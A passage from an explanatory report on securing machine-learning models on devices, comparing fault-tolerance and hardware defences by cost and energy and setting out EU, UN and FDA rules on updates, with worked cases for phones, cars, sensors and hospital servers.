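| Adaptive Clipper | 5 | 0.30% | 82.6% | 24.2% | 11.3% |
| Ranger | 2 | 0.65% | 85.7% | 24.8% | 9.8% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 6 | 0.30% | 77.0% | 50.0% | 8.4% |
| Median filter | 10 | 0.65% | 76.0% | 15.5% | 26.8% |
| Triple calculation | 5 | 200% | 85.7% | 0% | 11.9% |

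The ranking of the defences depends on the type of fault. Swap ReLU6 has the smallest loss from calculation errors but the largest from a weight flip. The median filter works well against weight flips but makes calculation errors worse.

Swap ReLU6's good result also depends on the baseline. Its model starts at only 77.0% accuracy and loses 8.4% of that, ending at about 70.6%. The unprotected model starts at 85.7% and loses 18.9% of that, ending at about 69.5%. A buyer who saw only the losses would think the method had more than halved the damage, but the two models end with nearly the same accuracy.

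The ranking of the methods changes again on other networks. On SqueezeNet, triple calculation reduced the loss caused by calculation errors only slightly, from 37.9% to 37.4%, while Adaptive Clipper reduced it to 8.5%. On MnasNet, only triple calculation helped against these errors, reducing the loss from 51.8% to 40.1%.

The time estimates leave out retraining, lost accuracy and some memory use. Averaged over the five networks, Adaptive Clipper adds about 1.4% and Ranger about 2.9%, although the paper's text swaps these two averages. Adaptive Clipper adds less time but, unlike Ranger, needs a complete retraining. The median filter needed about twice as much training as the original ResNet18, and on three of the five networks the result was too inaccurate to use. On MnasNet, it lowered normal accuracy from 83% to 35.4%. The 200% figure for triple calculation covers only arithmetic, not the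 memory for separate copies of the weights.

Esposito and colleagues estimated each method's overhead by counting the extra operations and giving each type a weight, such as 1 for a comparison and 3 for a multiplication. They did not time any of the methods, and a real accelerator might run some of these operations much more slowly than others. They also write that the median filter adds about three times as much time as Ranger, but their table lists the same figure for both on ResNet18.

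Results for accidental faults do not carry over to attacks. Ranger helped ResNet18 against random faults but not against CoarseHammer. The Torino tests also used networks with 32-bit weights, while CoarseHammer attacked quantized models.

### When a dedicated circuit saves energy

The efficiency argument for hardware is strongest for work that a device does constantly. Suppose that, in the earlier electricity example, a $1 circuit removes the software's extra 0.1 joules per inference. The circuit would pay for itself in about seven months on the camera and in about 4,900 years on the phone. A phone maker might still want it for other reasons, such as shortening a delay.

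Some protections use a lot of energy even in dedicated circuits. Lee and colleagues report that the most direct design for the masked accelerator would have used 37.9 times as much energy as an unprotected one, compared with 5.5 times for the final design. The designers reduced the figure partly by allowing only weights that are powers of two, a restriction that applies to every model the chip runs. Multiplying by 4, for instance, only moves the bits two places to the left, which is much easier to mask than an ordinary multiplication. Accuracy hardly changed for detecting abnormal heart rhythms or epileptic seizures, but other tasks may need more precise weights.

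A dedicated circuit also takes up silicon in every device. At Cambridge's price of $5,000 for an eight-inch wafer, each square millimetre costs about 16 cents, ignoring waste and faulty chips. The masked accelerator needs 64% more area, which would add about $1 to a chip of 10 square millimetres. Lee and colleagues also describe a circuit that detects disturbances to the chip's clock. It needs only 5.9% more area, which would add about 9 cents to the same chip.

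The cheaper circuit protects against a different threat. In tests it detected all 3 million clock disturbances and all 100,000 electromagnetic ones, but it cannot detect a fault aimed precisely at another part of the chip. It also would not stop Rowhammer in a separate memory chip. The RP2350 has detectors for sudden changes in voltage, but two of the successful attacks avoided them by using a laser or focused electromagnetic pulses. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how well the detectors work.

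Even a suitable circuit is wasted if nobody turns it on, as happened with the signature check on the Teclast tablets.

### What it is worth to be able to change a defence

The break-even example assumed that both defences would keep working for five years. If attackers break one of them, the company can replace the software but not the hardware part. Being able to replace the software later has an *option value*, even if the company never does so.

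Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone finds a way past either defence and starts corrupting models on customers' devices. Without a fix, the damage averages $5 for every device sold. A software fix costs $0.3 million and prevents 90% of the damage, because some devices never receive it. For each device, the expected damage is then 20% of $5, or $1.00, with the hardware part and $0.10 with the software. The software also has an expected repair cost of 20% of $0.3 million, or $60,000. The break-even equation becomes

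1.56 million + 0.10 × *N* = 0.3 million + 2.00 × *N*

which gives about 663,000 devices instead of 1.2 million. With 1.2 million devices, the option to change the defence is worth about $0.85 per device, nearly as much as the hardware part itself. A 20% chance of failure may be optimistic for a new scheme, since researchers broke ARROWCLOAK the year after its publication.

The option is worth much less against theft, because a fix can't undo copies already made and might prevent 10% of the damage instead of 90%. With the other numbers unchanged, the option would be worth about $0.05 per device. A company that mainly fears theft therefore has more reason to pay for strong protection at the start.

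Keeping the option to update a defence also costs money. The company has to retain people who understand the defence, protect its signing keys and maintain a way to deliver updates, and it loses the option if it stops. A hybrid can keep part of the option's value if its fixed circuits are general enough to support a different program later. The accelerator that accepts only powers of two gives up some of that flexibility to save energy.

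Protecting a device sometimes means giving up one way of updating it. Researchers at the security firm Hextree found a fifth way to extract secrets from the original RP2350 microcontroller. Owners can block it on existing chips by permanently changing a setting, but those chips can then no longer receive new firmware over USB.

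## What organisations that ship models must do and decide

A company can use a protection only if it controls the part of the device that the protection changes. An app developer can replace its model and code but cannot choose the phone that runs them. A device maker chooses the chip but depends on the chip maker for firmware fixes. The chip maker designs the circuits and decides which attacks on them count as flaws.

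### Who decides what counts as a flaw

MediaTek's response to the electromagnetic attack on its Dimensity 7300 chip shows why that last decision matters. In a reply that Ledger quotes, MediaTek says such attacks are out of scope for a consumer chip and leaves countermeasures to the makers of products with higher security needs. MediaTek informed the affected phone makers, but they cannot add a countermeasure to phones they have already sold.

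MediaTek does accept some flaws that require physical access, such as the preloader flaw it patched in the same chip. The difference seems to be that the preloader contained a logic error, whereas the electromagnetic pulses made correct code misbehave. Qualcomm confirmed its boot ROM flaw as a vulnerability even though it cannot repair chips already in use, but Kaspersky attributes that flaw to a programming mistake too. The two companies may therefore use similar criteria for what counts as a vulnerability.

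Chip makers also influence how urgent a flaw looks. MediaTek rates the severity of its own flaws with a standard scoring system but reserves the right to depart from it. It aims to address reported flaws within 90 days. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) adds that device makers receive patches at least two months before publication. App developers normally learn of a flaw only at publication.

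### The rules and their dates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not software that people only access remotely. A company that ships a model can therefore have duties that it would avoid by offering the same model through a website.

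The maker of a finished product has to handle vulnerabilities in all its components, including the ones it buys. A camera maker is responsible for a flaw in its chip's firmware, even if only the chip maker can write the fix. It must also decide for itself which attacks matter rather than simply copy the chip maker's view. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer must judge risk by the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, even if this differs from its own appetite for risk. It is foreseeable that people will lose their phones, so a phone maker should at least consider physical attacks that its supplier excludes.

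Three of the Act's duties matter most for deployed models:

- The manufacturer must provide a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Five years is a minimum rather than a default, as the European Commission stressed in its draft guidance of March 2026. A product that people will probably keep for ten years needs longer support.
- It must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from updates that change functions.
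- It must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days after a fix for the final report.

The reporting duty continues after support ends, but it may not cover model theft. Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A thief who copies a model from their own phone is the owner, so the theft alone probably would not require a report.

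The Act excludes cars and medical devices that already fall under the EU's main vehicle-safety and medical-device laws. For cars, UN Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle type's life, and Regulation 156 requires a controlled process for software updates. The EU and many countries outside it apply both regulations, but the United States does not. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they might have. The manufacturer can then release those changes without a new application.

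Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against threats such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these rules to allow time for technical standards and other support (Mayer Brown, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates.

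| Rules | Products | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software with a data connection | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under listed EU safety laws |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Road vehicles | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
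| FDA change control plans | Medical devices sold in the United States | Available under a law of December 2022 |

A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements does not satisfy Article 15's accuracy requirements. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law, but the Commission must take the article into account when writing new vehicle rules.

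The Commission published the final version of its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) treats it as adopted on that day, while cyberresilienceact.eu says that formal adoption will follow once every language version is ready. Either way, the guidance does not bind the courts. As of July 2026, manufacturers also had no approved technical standard they could follow to gain a legal presumption of compliance.

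### When a retrained model is both a fix and a change

Suppose someone shows that a printed pattern hides people from a company's person detector, and the company responds with adversarial training. In Costa and Pinto's tests, this made a person detector much harder to mislead but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 12.5 percentage points. Shipping the new weights as a security fix therefore also changes how well the product detects people.

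The Cyber Resilience Act treats an updated product as a new one if the update is a *substantial modification*, and the manufacturer must then assess its compliance again. According to the Act's introductory text, a security update may alter functions or performance without being a substantial modification if its sole purpose is to reduce cybersecurity risk and the product's intended purpose stays the same. The retrained detector would probably meet both conditions.

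If a camera is part of a burglar alarm, an update with a retrained model that misses more people on ordinary images could make a break-in easier. The update might therefore count as a substantial modification, because an update that adds security risks the manufacturer had not foreseen can be one. The European Commission's draft tells manufacturers to consider whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes known attacks more likely or increases the damage they would do. None of its examples of software updates involves a retrained model.

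Adding a new function makes the problem harder. If the new weights also recognise cyclists, the company has to assess that change separately, even if it arrives in the same file as the fix. The duty to separate security updates from feature updates is difficult to apply because nobody can split one set of weights into the fix and the new function. The company could train one model with only the fix and another with both changes, but it would then have to test both. The Act does not make clear whether "technically feasible" requires this.

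The Act also leaves open when an adversarial example counts as a vulnerability. A manufacturer must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and nearly every image classifier has adversarial examples. Under the Act, however, a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. A pattern that works from a printed sign outdoors could meet that test, but an altered digital image that nobody can feed into the camera probably would not.

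Some fixes for model theft are more likely than retraining to count as substantial modifications. In one of the Commission's draft examples, a program that encrypts files on the user's device starts sending them to the manufacturer's server instead. The change is meant to improve security, but it alters what the product does and where the data goes. An app developer that responds to theft by moving its model from the phone to a server would be making a similar change. In another draft example, a product comes to depend on an outside company to manage encryption keys. A developer should therefore check the rules before making a model's decryption depend on another company's online service.

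The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, argues in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the final version makes routine security fixes less likely to cause heavy compliance work. The guidance still leaves room for dispute because, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a security update may count as a substantial modification if it brings "new or increased" risks that the manufacturer did not foresee, for example by materially altering data flows.

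The same retrained detector raises different questions under the other rules:

| Rules | What the company must do | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Repeat the assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | How much accuracy a system can lose on ordinary inputs in exchange for resisting attacks |
| UN Regulation 156 | Record whether the update affects an approved system, such as automatic braking, and involve the approval authority if it does | How much testing shows that new weights leave an approved function unaffected |
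| FDA plan | Run the planned tests and release the update if it is within the plan; otherwise decide whether the change needs a new application | When new weights count as only a security change, since they can also alter diagnoses |

Planning for model changes before the first sale helps under most of these rules. The FDA's plans exist for this purpose. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned for in the original assessment, and the Commission's draft does the same for functions that the original risk assessment covered. A developer could state in advance that it expects to retrain the model twice a year for the same categories, and that no release may lower accuracy in any category by more than two percentage points. The detector above would break that limit, so the developer would know early that it needs a fuller review.

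A camera sold before 11 December 2027 does not have to meet the Act's main requirements unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification. The manufacturer must then comply in full before it releases the modified version. If the camera's hardware cannot support a required protection, adding the cyclist function in 2028 may be impractical, but the manufacturer can still release a fix that only improves security. The rule could discourage companies from improving old devices, but it also stops them from adding risky features to hardware that cannot support the required protections.

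### A phone app with a valuable model

The main threat is a competitor who buys a phone, installs the app and copies the model. The developer usually cannot put its own program in the phone's trusted execution environment, so it must rely mostly on software. A reasonable mix is a watermark, a check that stops the model from running in other apps, and a method like DynaMO that never restores the original weights. These make copying slower, but Huang and colleagues conclude from their survey that existing defences for models on phones are only partial and have security, performance and deployment drawbacks.

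The developer has to decide which models to ship. If a stolen copy of a model would cost it $10 million, it could keep that model on a server and put a smaller one in the app. It could also release a model only when a better version is nearly ready, so that a stolen copy soon loses value.

The developer can update its own model and code within days, but does not control the phone's operating system or TEE. When support ends, the developer can remove the app from the store, but the copies on people's phones remain. The last version should tell users that support has ended and, if the model's answers could cause harm, stop giving them.

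An app's purpose can also change which rules apply. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that checks photographs of skin for signs of melanoma and refers users to a dermatologist. Regulators may treat such an app as a medical device, so its developer should find out whether they do before choosing a defence that needs frequent changes.

### A car perception system

For a car that detects pedestrians, wrong answers matter more than theft of the model. Wrong answers can come from misleading inputs, corrupted memory or a tampered update. Adversarial training helps with some misleading inputs. A radar or another independent sensor can help with others, because a pattern printed on a sign may mislead a camera without changing the radar's reading. The car should also have ECC memory, a signature check at start-up and an update system such as Uptane. The extra sensor, the ECC memory and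 the signature check depend on parts that the carmaker has to choose before production.

The carmaker should also buy more computing capacity than the first model needs. A more robust replacement may have to be larger, and a car whose AI accelerator is already fully used cannot run it at the required speed.

Updates normally come through the carmaker, but a chip supplier may have to write the firmware and an approval authority may have to review the change. Regulation 156 requires a car to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails, so the carmaker cannot rely on rollback protection that blocks every older version as soon as a download begins.

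Cars often remain in use after manufacturers lose interest in updating them. Regulation 155 defines the period after production as lasting until no vehicles of that type remain in operation, so a manufacturer's responsibility continues after production ends. The manufacturer should secure chip support for as much of that period as possible and decide in advance what to do if the chip maker stops providing it. If a flaw cannot be fixed, the safest choice may be to switch off the assisted driving function. The manufacturer should tell buyers about this possibility before the sale.

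### A battery sensor without a network

One example is a sensor that monitors the sound of a factory motor and warns when a bearing is wearing out. It has no radio, and a technician reads it through a cable. The main threats are that someone could replace its software to hide a fault or copy the model through the same cable.

Hardware defences are more attractive for devices that need a visit for each software update. If visiting a sensor costs $50, updating 10,000 of them costs $500,000. The maker should choose a microcontroller with a signature check at start-up, protected storage for keys and a lockable debug port. On very small devices, developers often build the model into the firmware (Vakulenko, 2020, *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*), so one signature check covers both.

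Masking would be hard to justify unless the model is very valuable. Suppose the sensor's battery lasts five years and the model uses half of the energy. If masking multiplied the model's energy use by 5.5, as in the chip described earlier, the sensor would use 3.25 times as much energy (0.5 + 0.5 × 5.5), and the battery would last about a year and a half.

A sensor with no network connection can still fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a cable connection to another device can be enough. A sensor that only lights a lamp and has no data connection may fall outside it. If the sensor has a sealed battery that lasts three years, the maker can probably set a three-year support period. If the battery is replaceable, a technician can install updates while changing it, but the sensor may stay in use long after support ends. Printing the date support ends on the case would help a factory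 that keeps no list of its sensors.

### A language model on a customer's GPUs

If a hospital runs a developer's language model on its own servers, an employee could copy the weights. The developer can require GPUs with confidential computing and release the decryption key only after checking the server's attestation. Someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestation, so the contract should also restrict who may open the servers. For a very valuable model, the developer could insist on a data centre run by a company that neither side controls. Putting a different watermark in each customer's copy may help to trace a leak, although the thief could damage the watermark by training the model further.

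Other programs on the hospital's GPU might corrupt the model or read patients' data, so the hospital's administrators should turn on ECC, configure the IOMMU and avoid sharing the GPU with people they do not trust.

The developer supplies new weights, the GPU maker supplies firmware and drivers, and the hospital decides when to install them. The contract should set a deadline for installing security updates and give the developer a way to confirm which version is installed. It should also cover any further training the hospital does on its own records, since the developer's next version might not work with those changes.

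Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a developer can stop fixing old versions if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without buying hardware. If the next version contains a larger model that needs twice as much GPU memory, the developer may have to keep fixing the old version for customers whose cards cannot run the new one. The developer should estimate the cost of this extra support before replacing a small model with a large one.

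When support ends, the developer can let the decryption key expire so that the model stops working. This limits the use of an insecure version but takes away a tool the hospital may depend on. The developer and the hospital should agree on the expiry date and a replacement in the original contract. Expiry also doesn't prevent someone from using a copy of the weights made while the key still worked.

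### Buying hardware early or relying on software

Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) is a framework and certification programme for secure connected devices. It recommends that chips include a hardware root of trust, with protected keys and a checked start-up. Writing for Arm, Vakulenko argues that a device must be able to verify that its model is genuine, and that attackers must not be able to inspect the model. Arm benefits from this advice because it sells designs for security circuits, but the argument also applies to other companies' designs.

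The best reason to buy a root of trust early is that a maker that puts one in every device can later add encrypted models, replace their keys and check new kinds of updates. Vakulenko gives the example of a factory run by an outside contractor, where protecting model keys from everyone in the building is difficult and expensive. If the chips already contain secret starting keys when they reach the factory, the maker can use those to deliver the model's key later, even after the customer has connected the device. Without the starting keys, the maker has no equally safe way to add the protection afterwards.

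Vakulenko also points out that physical attacks on many devices are expensive, but secrets from one device can allow a software attack on millions. This is a good reason to give every device its own key. Separate keys do less to prevent theft of the model, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

One argument against spending early on hardware protection is that the circuits may contain a flaw that lasts as long as the device. The maker may also leave the protection off, as Teclast did, or pay for it in products whose models nobody wants to steal. A root of trust can keep the decryption key in a protected area, but that does not by itself hide the weights once the accelerator starts using them, so organisations still need a plan to protect the running model.

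The argument for software starts with how quickly defences fail. Researchers broke ARROWCLOAK within about a year, while many devices have to last five years or more. A company that spends its money on engineers and a good update system can respond to attacks it did not foresee, use the same defence on several chips, and avoid guessing which circuits its future models will need.

Software defences can be replaced, but something must check the replacement. An attacker who controls the operating system can alter an ordinary app's signature check, and can reinstall an old version if no protected counter prevents it. Updates also stop when the company stops paying people to maintain the software. After that, a device with good hardware protection may remain harder to tamper with than one that relied on regular fixes.

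For most new devices, the better choice is to buy a few general hardware features (signature checks, protected keys, a rollback counter and a lockable debug port) and keep model-specific defences in software. A secure element with many of these features costs less than a dollar, and they remain useful when the model changes. Masked circuits and other specialised hardware make sense only when a physical attack is likely enough to justify their price and energy use. App developers cannot add hardware to their users' phones, so they have to choose carefully which models they ship.

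### Questions for a chip supplier

A device maker has the most influence over a chip supplier before it signs the purchase contract. In an example from the European Commission's draft, a phone's support period runs from the date of its sale. If a maker sells one device model for three years and supports each unit for five, it needs firmware fixes for eight years after the first sale. Some suppliers may refuse to promise this, and the maker should find out before designing the chip into a product.

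1. Until what date will you fix security flaws in this chip's firmware, and does the price include those fixes?
2. Which attacks do you consider out of scope? Will you tell us if researchers succeed with one of them?
3. How long before publication do we receive patches, and do we still receive them if we buy the chip through another company?
4. Which version of the boot ROM is in the chips we will receive? Does it have any known flaws, and how can we identify corrected chips?
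5. If someone steals a signing key, can devices already in use switch to another? How many spare keys do they hold?
6. How many times can we raise the rollback counter before it runs out?
7. Can the TEE control the accelerator, how much memory can it protect, and may other companies run their models there?
8. Does the chip encrypt data in external memory and correct bit flips? Are these protections on by default, and how much do they slow a model of our size?
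9. Can we lock the debug port and still open it safely for repairs?
10. Can the device use separate keys to check the firmware and the model if they come from different companies?
11. Which independent laboratory tested the protections, against which attacks, and with the same settings that we will use?
12. If you stop making the chip or go out of business, who will be able to sign new firmware?
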